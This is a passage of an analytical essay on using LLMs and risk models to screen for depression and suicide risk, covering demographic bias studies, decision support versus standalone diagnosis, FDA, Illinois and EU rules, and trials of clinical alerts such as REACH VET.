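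This is weak evidence that the instruction reduced bias. Junias and colleagues write that the gap in sensitivity was statistically significant without the instruction, but their table gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With five examples in the prompt, the cues and the instruction together lowered balanced accuracy from 77% to 69% for women and from 69% to 65% for men.

A model can have equal sensitivity for women and men but unequal predictive value. With three examples and the fairness instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 76% of depressed people of each gender, but 66% of the women it flagged had depression, compared with 36% of the men. The figure was lower for men because depression was less common among them and the model raised more false alarms among healthy men than healthy women.

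No prompt consistently reduced the differences by race. With one example and no extra instructions, balanced accuracy was 84% for African American participants, 69% for Hispanic ones and 66% for White ones.

### When distress sounds different

Adding more people from a group helps only if the model can find signs of depression in their language. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 868 Americans, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. The participants completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook status updates.

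White participants with more severe depression used words such as "I" and "me" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not vary with severity. In the whole sample, 23 groups of related words that expressed negative emotion were linked to depression. Five of them, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were linked to depression only in White participants.

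Rai and colleagues then trained one model on each group and tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means the model explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and 0.13 means it explained less than 2%. Training the model on Black participants alone did not help, and models that used embeddings instead of word counts showed the same pattern. Rai told Science News that the team repeated the experiment many times because they suspected a mistake (*Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*).

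Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, finds it odd that the model trained on Black participants worked better on White ones, since models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. Chance could explain this, because with about 434 people in each group, the difference between 0.20 and 0.13 is within sampling error, though the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is not. Wang also points out that the researchers used embeddings from an existing model without fine-tuning it, which usually gives worse results.

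De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting matters more. Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations. If so, the gap could be smaller in interviews. GPT-4o-mini's results on DAIC-WOZ fit this idea, because its balanced accuracy was highest for African American participants. But only nine of them had depression, and the virtual interviewer asked directly about mental health. A clinic still can't assume that a model works equally well for its Black patients.

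Markers can also give inconsistent results within one language. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that "I" contributed little to predicting depression, partly because depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence. *Linguistic Analysis for Identifying Depression and Subsequent Suicidal Ideation on Weibo* also used Weibo posts but found that "I" distinguished depressed users from others.

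An LLM may respond to the language of a text as well as its content. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated the same description of a friend's depression almost equally in English (68.2) and Chinese (66.7), but its self-rated likelihood of recommending a therapist fell from 81 in English to 72 in Chinese.

### Who gets the diagnosis

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that clinicians diagnose some groups differently. Clinicians are more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in African American patients with mood symptoms, while they tend to diagnose a mood disorder in White patients with similar symptoms. They also diagnose depression more often in women than in men with the same questionnaire scores.

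A model trained on diagnosis codes learns these habits. Suppose a hospital has 200 women and 200 men with depression, and its doctors have coded 120 of the women and 60 of the men. If a model reproduces the codes perfectly, researchers who test it only against the codes will find a sensitivity of 100% for both groups and no sign of bias. If they test it against independent interviews, they will find a sensitivity of 60% for women and 30% for men.

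Other stand-ins for illness can have the same effect. McCalla and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocated extra care by using the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill people were. It gave Black patients lower priority than equally ill White patients.

Questionnaires don't depend on a clinician's judgement, but they may have biases of their own. Depression in men often shows up as irritability, aggression or drinking, and none of the nine items on the PHQ-9 covers these directly. A depressed man with mainly these signs might therefore score below the usual cutoff of 10. A semi-structured interview would help only if the clinician recognised the signs.

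### Notes about boys and notes about girls

Notes may differ even among patients with the same label. Ive and colleagues studied anxiety using records from Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center, whose database covers about 1.3 million patients and 63 million notes from 2009 to 2022. They grouped children by their age at first anxiety diagnosis (5, 8, 10, 12 or 15). They matched each child with another of the same age and sex who had no anxiety diagnosis, and used only notes written before the diagnosis. They fine-tuned a transformer for each age group.

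The models performed poorly for everyone, with an average accuracy of 61% when guessing would give 50%. They missed 45% of girls with anxiety and 36% of boys with anxiety, and they missed a larger share of girls in all five age groups. They also missed a larger share of children from other racial groups than of White children, by an average of 5 percentage points, but this gap was less consistent and reversed at age 10.

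Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average. Ive and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount and kind of information in the notes explain the gap, but length alone is an unlikely cause. At age 15, boys' and girls' notes were almost equally long, yet the gap was 13 points. The models' input was also limited to 1,000 tokens per child, roughly 730 words for both sexes, which excluded most of the extra text.

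The content of the notes seems a better explanation. Among the five-year-olds, girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, while boys' notes often came from specialists in neurology or gastroenterology. A model's predictions could therefore depend on the kind of clinic a child attended.

The researchers' most successful correction was to remove from the training notes the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive vocabulary. They then retrained the models and tested them on the original notes. The table shows the share of children with anxiety whom the models missed.

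| Age at diagnosis | Boys, before | Girls, before | Boys, after | Girls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 37% | 34% | 36% |
| 8 | 58% | 62% | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 28% | 36% | 27% | 41% |
| 12 | 28% | 36% | 39% | 48% |
| 15 | 42% | 55% | 36% | 43% |

Ive and colleagues report that the average gap shrank by 27%, while overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But at age 5 the gap closed almost entirely because the model missed more boys. At age 8 the model caught more children of both sexes, but false alarms rose from 14% to 44% of healthy boys and from 17% to 35% of healthy girls. At age 10 the gap grew. Each test set had roughly 850 to 1,280 children, so chance could account for several points in any one age group.

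Replacing names and pronouns with neutral words did not reduce the gap on its own. Deleting "she" from a note leaves all the other differences in place, so clinics cannot rely on this obvious remedy alone. Swapping "he" and "she" instead can create patients with unrealistic combinations of symptoms.

Because the labels were diagnosis codes, the study cannot show how many anxious girls or boys the clinicians never diagnosed.

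### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers can test LLMs for bias more directly by giving a model the same case twice and changing only who the patient is. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, describes how to build such pairs. For example, researchers might change "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male" and keep the symptoms, medical history and medicines the same. They exclude conditions such as pregnancy, where the swap would make no sense.

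McCalla and colleagues asked ten versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral for a single diagnosis for each of 1,152 invented descriptions of patients with eating problems. Each description opened with the patient's gender, race, age group, wealth, fluency in English and whether they lived in a city. Half of the descriptions were clear cases of anorexia, and the other half were ambiguous.

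In the clear cases, the models nearly always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients and 25% of White patients. The rate of depression diagnoses was 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely to receive that diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio.

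The models never diagnosed depression in White women in 720 attempts, so, given these averages, they must have diagnosed it in about half of the White men. Black men had lower odds of the diagnosis than White men, so the higher rate for Black patients came entirely from women. The absence of diagnoses in White women is surprising because the ten models had very different overall rates of depression diagnosis. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical in each comparison, but an accidental difference in the text could produce the same pattern. Other researchers could check this because the descriptions are public.

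The study's ambiguous cases appear to rest on only three clinical descriptions, each combined with 192 identities, so the results may not apply to other symptoms. The cases had no correct answer, so the study measured inconsistency rather than error. A model that could list several possible diagnoses might have varied less. The tested models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may behave differently.

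Smaller studies have found weaker effects. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) varied the gender of the patient and the patient's partner in 30 published cases of anorexia or bulimia. ChatGPT-4 estimated a slightly lower mental quality of life for men (12.8 out of 100, compared with 15.1 for women), but its ratings of eating disorder symptoms did not differ. Those ratings averaged 5.6 out of 6, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

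*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave four LLMs ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was omitted, implied or stated. According to *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), the diagnoses stayed mostly the same, but the recommended treatment often changed when the patient was African American. Pendse and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 97 training cases from the American Psychiatric Association. According to *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026), the test found demographic differences in the diagnoses and disagreements with the correct answers.

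Researchers can also change a patient's race inside the model instead of in the text. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes altering the part of OLMo's internal representation that encodes race. OLMo rated Black patients at higher risk of depression than White patients.

The evidence from medicine as a whole is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of racial or ethnic bias. Several reported clear differences between groups, but one found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

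One reason for the disagreement may be random variation in LLMs' answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a short demographic description to medical questions changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) warns that studies rarely compare such figures with how often answers change when the text stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* includes a check that replaces a name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If this changes as many answers as changing the gender does, gender is probably not the cause.

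Random variation explains little of what McCalla and colleagues found. When they reran 192 of the descriptions on eight of the models with a slightly different randomness setting, 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same.

Stating a patient's identity outright is also a stronger cue than most transcripts contain. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of patients simulated by LLMs, cautions that results obtained with explicit labels may not apply where identity is only implied. Real transcripts contain hints of identity such as names, dialect and mentions of a husband or a church. A clinic could test the influence of these hints by changing them in old transcripts, but it would have to keep the symptoms the same.

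### Compared with biased clinicians

Supporters of screening software can reasonably reply that clinicians are biased too, so a flawed tool might still be an improvement. There is some evidence for this. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLMs and 232 mental health professionals on the same cases. The patients had obsessive-compulsive disorder or a substance use disorder. Some had also experienced trauma, but only after their symptoms began, so it should not have affected the diagnosis.

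The trauma influenced both the models and the professionals. All four models rated post-traumatic stress disorder as much more likely when the case mentioned it. But when the models had to choose a single diagnosis for the patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, they were right significantly more often than the professionals. The study tested bias about a patient's history, not about race or gender. McCalla and colleagues did not compare their models with clinicians, so their results can't show whether models or clinicians are more biased.

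To settle the question for a particular tool, researchers would need to compare clinicians working with and without it, ideally by assigning clinics at random. Independent interviewers would assess a sample of patients from each group, whether or not those patients had been flagged. The invented figures below show the share of people with depression whom clinicians might identify.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
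|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| With tool 1 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| With tool 2 | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| With tool 3 | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

Tool 1 helps both groups and narrows the gap between them. Tool 2 also helps both groups but widens the gap, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to use it. Tool 3 has the smallest gap, but only because clinicians using it miss more people in group A, much as the corrected model for five-year-olds missed more boys. Researchers would also have to report false alarms in each group, since a tool could raise sensitivity in group B by flagging most of the group, healthy or not.

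Such a study would have to be large. With 100 depressed people in each group, the estimated gap in sensitivity would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. If 10% of patients have depression, that means about 1,000 interviews per group with the tool and another 1,000 per group without it.

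## The argument for decision support rather than standalone diagnosis

With each of those three invented tools, a clinician still makes the diagnosis and the software only informs it. In standalone diagnosis, the system's output becomes the diagnosis without a clinician's own assessment. In-Mind's *Diagnosed by AI*, an article for general readers, takes the usual view that software could point out signs of a mental illness and a psychotherapist could then examine whether the person has it. Burdisso and colleagues, who exposed the interviewer shortcut, also want such systems used only as support tools. But a company can call almost any product "decision support", so the term needs a stricter definition.

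### What makes a tool decision support

A tool supports a decision if the clinician can see the basis for its output, seek more information and disagree. Suppose software analyses the transcript of a woman's appointment and gives her a high score for depression. Her doctor would need to see which remarks or records led to the score, have time to ask her about them, and be able to reject the score before it affects her care or enters her record as a diagnosis.

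Chen and colleagues suggest alerting doctors during the visit, because doctors can more easily seek more information while the patient is still in the room. These early alerts would be less accurate, however, since the team's LLM did much worse on the patient's opening words than on the whole conversation.

One way to place a tool between support and standalone diagnosis is to ask what happens if the clinician does nothing.

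| Output | What the clinician receives | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Possible disorders, with quotations for and against each | Nothing happens |
| Alert | A prompt to assess the patient for depression | Nothing happens, but the record may show an ignored alert |
| Drafted symptom rating | A completed rating scale to edit and sign | The draft may stay in the record unchecked |
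| Automatic referral | A notice that the software has referred the patient | The patient goes to a specialist |
| Standalone diagnosis | A diagnosis already in the record | The diagnosis stands |

If software drafts a rating and the clinician signs it without reading it, the software has rated the patient. An automatic referral bypasses the first clinician, but it is not a standalone diagnosis if the specialist makes a new assessment.

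The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a similar scale in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as LLMs. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the scale runs from non-directive information, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous actions. A second scale measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Software can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, software that automatically sends patients a questionnaire is autonomous but fairly harmless. A ranked list of possible diagnoses that omits bipolar disorder leaves the decision to the doctor, but it could lead the doctor to prescribe an antidepressant alone, which can trigger mania.

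### Five premises

The argument against standalone diagnosis has five premises:

1. Many of the people whom the software flags do not have the disorder.
2. Text leaves out information that a diagnosis needs.
3. The software's errors can be hidden, and can affect some groups more than others.
4. A clinician can correct those errors.
5. Someone must be accountable for the diagnosis.

False alarms, missing information and hidden errors are reasons not to rely on the output alone, but they could also be reasons not to use the software at all. The case for decision support therefore depends heavily on whether clinicians can correct the software's errors. Accountability is a separate concern, because it would matter even if the software were very accurate.

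### How many positives are false

In the primary care recordings, the LLM flagged 74% of the patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and left about 67% of the others unflagged. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients at the study's prevalence of 23%, and to 1,000 at a clinic where only 8% score 10 or more.

| | 23% prevalence | 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed patients | 230 | 80 |
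| Correctly flagged | 170 | 59 |
| Missed | 60 | 21 |
| Wrongly flagged | 254 | 304 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 16% |

At the second clinic, five out of six flags are wrong, even though the software is the same. If the clinic treated each flag as a diagnosis, 304 people would wrongly have depression on their records. Specificity would have to rise from 67% to about 99.3%, with the same sensitivity, for nine out of ten flags there to be right.

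One objection is that doctors make many mistakes too. The meta-analysis that Chen and colleagues used for comparison implies that primary care doctors wrongly diagnosed depression in about 19% of patients without it, whereas the LLM wrongly flagged 33%. The LLM also caught more cases, and its flags were about as reliable as the doctors' diagnoses.

The objection is partly right. On this rough comparison, a positive predictive value of 40% does not make the software worse than a doctor. But 40% is a poor standard for a diagnosis by either. The comparison better supports combining the two, which would help if doctors and software tend to make different mistakes.

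False alarms are a much bigger problem for rare outcomes. Suppose that 15 of 100,000 patients will die by suicide in the next year, and that a model has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is far better than the depression results. It would flag 12 of the 15 and 4,999 of the other 99,985 patients, so about 1 in 420 flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only 12 patients.

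A clinician cannot correct these errors about suicide risk as easily as errors about depression. Asking a flagged patient about the nine symptoms of depression can show that she is not depressed now. Asking about suicidal thoughts is worthwhile, but a patient who has none today may still be at risk in six months. Because the clinic could not tell which 12 of the 5,011 people would otherwise die, it would have to offer all of them something useful and low-risk, such as a phone call.

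### Would the PHQ-9 do better?

The accuracy figures for depression measure how well the software reproduces PHQ-9 results. That kind of test can't show that software is better than the questionnaire, because whenever the two disagree, the software counts as wrong.

A rough calculation shows how the errors add up. Suppose 114 of 1,000 patients have major depression. At the 85% sensitivity and specificity that Negeri and colleagues found for the PHQ-9, 230 patients would screen positive, the same share as in the primary care study. The table assumes that the software's flags depend only on whether a patient screens positive on the PHQ-9.

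| Method | Flagged, with major depression | Flagged, without it | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 97 | 133 | 42% |
| Software alone | 77 | 347 | 18% |
| Software, then PHQ-9 for those flagged | 72 | 98 | 42% |

Under this assumption, the software alone flags nearly twice as many people as the PHQ-9 and finds fewer with major depression. Using it to choose who fills in the questionnaire would mean 576 fewer patients had to do so, but would miss 25 depressed patients whom the PHQ-9 would have detected. The software would do better if it detected signs of depression that the questionnaire misses. Testing whether it does would require a study with independent diagnostic interviews.

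One reason Chen and colleagues give for using recordings anyway is that questionnaires add to patients' burden and cause survey fatigue. But they also note that patients usually answer the two-question PHQ-2 first and go on to the full PHQ-9 depending on the result, so the software would save many patients only two questions.

The other reason is stigma, which can make people reluctant to report symptoms. This reason is more promising, because someone might deny on a form that they feel low, then describe weeks of low mood to a doctor they trust. But a study that uses the PHQ-9 as its reference standard would count a correct flag for this patient as a false alarm, and software trained on such scores would learn to rate similar patients as healthy.

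At present, software that imitates the PHQ-9 adds little in a clinic that already gives everyone the questionnaire. It could be more useful in clinics that don't screen patients, or for helping clinicians follow a known patient's symptoms between appointments.

### Missing information and better models

A transcript often lacks facts that a diagnosis requires, such as a past manic episode or a thyroid result. Better models will not solve this if they only process existing text, but a system that can ask questions might. For example, it could ask a patient with low mood about past mania, drinking and medicines, then check the health record for test results.

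This weakens the premise considerably, because psychiatric diagnosis relies heavily on interviews. Some gaps would remain. A patient in a manic state may not think anything is wrong, so a clinician might need to speak to his wife. Someone also has to examine him and order tests. If the patient uses the system alone, nobody with clinical training sees its mistakes as they happen. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors.

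Missing information is therefore a strong argument against diagnosing from a transcript or notes, but a weaker one against AI systems in general.

### Hidden errors and audits

Clinicians' errors can also be hidden and uneven. Burdisso and colleagues mention that some psychiatrists expect AI to make mental health measurement more standardised and objective. Software is also easier to test for bias than a doctor, because an auditor can rerun it on altered transcripts.

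Audits can reveal patterns in a model's errors, but this helps only if the company lets auditors test the system and someone fixes what they find. A flaw in software is also more dangerous when many clinics use the same model. If one doctor tends to miss depression in men, a man can get a second opinion elsewhere, but if 500 clinics use a model with the same weakness, his second opinion may come from that model too. Clinicians who assess patients for themselves are less likely to all repeat one mistake, but they can't notice a pattern across thousands of patients, so a clinic needs both their judgement and regular audits.

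### When clinicians are scarce

If each assessment lasts 30 minutes, checking the 363 flags at the clinic with 8% prevalence would take about 182 hours, or roughly three hours for each depressed patient found. At 23% prevalence, checking flags would take about 75 minutes per depressed patient found.

Probably the most serious objection to this argument is that where people wait a year for an assessment, requiring one may leave many with no help at all. But patients with an unchecked diagnosis would still need a clinician for a prescription or for most kinds of therapy, and the 304 people with false alarms would join the same queue.

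A clinic could save more time by automating steps that don't require a diagnosis. It could send the PHQ-9 to all 363 flagged patients and assess only those who score 10 or more. By the study's standard, 59 people would need assessments, which would take about 30 hours in total. The software could also offer self-help material straight away.

To correct the software's errors, clinicians must also have enough time and be willing to overrule it. The experiment with antidepressant recommendations gives some reason to doubt that they will do so reliably.

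### Who answers for a mistake

If a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, someone should be able to explain the error, correct the record and change the treatment. A clinician can do all three. The company that makes an AI tool can pay compensation and fix its product, but it does not usually treat the patient.

Critics can reply that requiring a clinician to approve the result may only shift the blame to the clinician. Suppose a model relies on a hidden shortcut, and a psychologist approves its result after reading a sensible explanation. It would be unfair to hold the psychologist responsible for a flaw that only the model's developer could have found. It would be fairer to hold the developer responsible for how the system works and the clinician responsible for ignoring evidence about the patient.

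Accountability therefore requires a named person with the power to change the diagnosis, though it does not by itself require a clinician to approve every output in advance. A health service could in principle accept responsibility for an automated system, as long as patients could quickly reach someone who can overturn its results.

### The FDA's four criteria

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from the FDA's device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

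- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or discharge summaries.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

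Software that fails a criterion is not banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

The first criterion may separate tools that analyse speech from tools that analyse text. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online event in March, an official said software that makes mental health recommendations from voice characteristics would probably be a device. None of the agency's examples covers a program that receives only the words of a conversation.

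Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA's 2022 guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as failing the third criterion. The 2026 version drops that statement. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single score, provided a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. They note that the agency can withdraw this leniency, and warn that scores without proper validation may put patients at risk.

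A bare "67% probability of depression" would still have trouble meeting the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends describing the data and validation studies in plain language, and showing which facts about the patient are known or missing. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it counts as a device because doctors can't see which inputs it uses or which variables mattered most. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, counts as a device because it doesn't provide the full studies behind the ranking or identify which studies best match the patient.

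Software that uses an LLM can meet the fourth criterion if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Quotations from the patient would help, but they may not be what determined the score. The criterion is also about the software's intended use, so a product could meet it even if busy doctors accepted every result unread.

Urgent alerts are harder to exempt because the FDA thinks time pressure increases automation bias. A warning that a patient may attempt suicide tonight would therefore probably count as a device. A tool that told patients directly that they showed signs of depression would probably count as one too, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

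### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has stricter rules for therapists. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025 (Silverboard and Santana, 2025, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*). Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. They remain fully responsible for the output of any AI they use. They need the patient's written consent to record or transcribe a session for AI to process. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

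These rules broadly follow the distinction between support and standalone decisions, but another clause forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", with no exception for results that a professional reviews. The Act does not define the phrase. On a broad reading, a psychologist could not use software that looks for depression in a transcript, even as decision support. The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the clause would not stop a family doctor from using the same software.

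In the European Union, leaving the final decision to a clinician does not exempt software from device law. The Medical Device Regulation generally places software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes medical AI that needs such an assessment as high-risk.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires something close to decision support as defined above. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and override the result. The rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has since proposed a delay and lighter requirements for these devices.

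### What would justify more autonomy

In its discussion paper, the FDA considers an approach to judging generative AI that is partly inspired by how clinicians are "evaluated and credentialed", according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. The law firm Katten describes two stages of evaluation, benchmark tests and then confirmation in clinical use.

The second stage matters more for psychiatry. A medical student who passes a written exam has also spent years talking to patients. A model has not, and *MentalBench* found that models can do well on complete case summaries but badly on patients' partial accounts.

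The paper's ideas are not yet policy, and it proposes no rule changes. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper does not address whether the FDA already has the legal power to adopt them. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

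The evidence needed should depend on what the software does without a clinician's approval. The table suggests a standard for three steps.

| Step taken alone | Main risks | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a PHQ-9 | Worry and wasted time | It finds depressed patients whom the clinic's usual screening misses |
| Referring for assessment | Longer queues, and less attention to unflagged patients | Accuracy against independent interviews at new clinics, reported by group, and a trial that measures waiting times |
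| Recording a diagnosis | Wrong treatment and a lasting label | Accuracy at least equal to clinicians' in unselected patients, reliable handover of unclear cases, and a randomised trial in which patients fare at least as well |

For the last step, researchers would have to test whether the system can recognise depression and also rule out bipolar disorder and medical causes. They would also need a large trial to check for rare harms. If none of 1,000 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

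Approval also could not be permanent, because an update to the underlying LLM can change a screening tool's results even if the tool's vendor changes nothing. Katten reports that the FDA paper raises the possibility of monitoring that model as well as the finished product. A clinic could keep a set of old transcripts with independent diagnoses and retest the tool on them after each update, before letting the new version diagnose on its own.

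## How decision support performs when clinicians use it

The clinician who makes the final decision is supposed to catch the software's errors and act when it is right. Studies of systems in use suggest that clinicians can fail at both.

### From one flag to treatment

Suppose a woman with depression sees her doctor about headaches, and software gives the transcript of the visit a score of 62%. The clinic flags scores of 50% or more, so her doctor gets an alert. With a threshold of 65%, there would have been no alert. The alert might arrive after she has gone home. If it arrives in time, the doctor might close it unread, or ask "You're not feeling depressed, are you?" and move on when she says no. A proper assessment can also miss the depression. If the assessment does detect it, she may refuse treatment or wait months for it.

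The table shows how these losses could add up for 100 patients with depression.

| Stage | Patients remaining | Assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has depression | 100 | |
| Software flags the patient | 74 | 74% |
| Doctor decides to assess | 31 | 42% |
| Assessment detects the depression | 26 | 85% |
| Patient starts treatment | 13 | 50% |

The 74% is the sensitivity of the LLM tested on primary care recordings, and the 85% is that of the PHQ-9. The 42% rate comes from a trial of suicide alerts, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025). The last rate is invented and the others come from different settings, so the total is only an illustration. If doctors would have recognised half of the 13 treated patients anyway, the software would have added only six or seven.

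### Pop-up and passive alerts

Walsh and colleagues ran their trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that did not routinely screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographics, but not free text. The estimate was 2% or higher in 596 of 7,732 visits (8%). The computer randomly assigned each of these visits to either a pop-up alert on the clinician's screen or an alert line in the patient's summary panel, which the clinician had to notice and hover over.

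| | Pop-up alert (289 visits) | Passive alert (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, with no alerts, 8% of notes from visits with similar predicted risk contained an assessment. The pop-up therefore seems to have helped, while the passive alert was no better than having no alert. But most visits with the pop-up still led to no assessment, and when clinicians did decide to assess, nearly half the time the notes contained no assessment. Some of those clinicians may have assessed the patient without recording it, and others may have clicked the button without doing the assessment.

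The trial measured what clinicians did and was too small to show whether patients benefited. Neither group had a recorded suicide attempt in the next 30 days, although the model's average risk estimates of 3.4% and 3.3% imply about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The hospital may not have heard about every attempt, and the alerts may have prevented some. But the estimates imply about 10 attempts in the passive group alone, where clinicians rarely acted on the alert. The model's probabilities were probably much too high for these clinics, even if its ranking of patients was useful.

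### Outreach to veterans at high risk

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has tracked in much more detail what happens after a patient is flagged. Its REACH VET programme, used nationally since 2017, also relies on structured data. Each month it flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide, or about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and tries to contact them.

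McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, counted how many flagged patients reached each step. The percentages below are shares of all patients flagged that month.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 6,334 | 6,624 |
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 5,484 (87%) | 6,485 (98%) |
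| Clinician acknowledged it | 3,200 (51%) | 6,008 (91%) |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 2,923 (46%) | 5,796 (88%) |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 2,736 (43%) | 5,665 (86%) |
| Clinician reached the patient | 2,024 (32%) | 4,020 (61%) |

At first, most losses occurred between the coordinator and the clinician. By the end of 2018, the weakest step was reaching the patient, which a more accurate model would not fix.

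The programme had no randomised comparison group, so McCarthy and colleagues compared changes over time. The share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people flagged at their worst tend to improve. Among patients just below the threshold, the share fell by 4 points, a difference of 6 points between the groups. The same calculation for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, gave a difference of 4 points, so the programme's apparent effect is about 2 points.

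Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points. This is a large change for groups so similar in age and sex, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Flagged patients also missed slightly fewer appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan (a written guide to coping with a suicidal crisis).

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no association between the programme and deaths from suicide or from all causes. At 24 months, the estimates were compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. The researchers calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. They also suggest that people who die by suicide tend to be older than those who survive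 an attempt, are more often male and use more lethal methods. A programme could therefore prevent attempts without preventing many deaths.

Many more patients are missed because their risk scores fall below the threshold for a flag. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that only 1 in 2,000 flags was followed by a suicide, and that the model missed 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide. Nearly all of these deaths would have occurred even if clinicians had saved every patient the model flagged.

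### What these results imply for text

The Vanderbilt and VA systems are useful evidence about what happens after an alert, because a busy doctor can dismiss a pop-up regardless of the data behind it. Their results cannot be used to estimate the accuracy of a system that analyses text, and clinicians might respond differently to an alert that quotes the patient.

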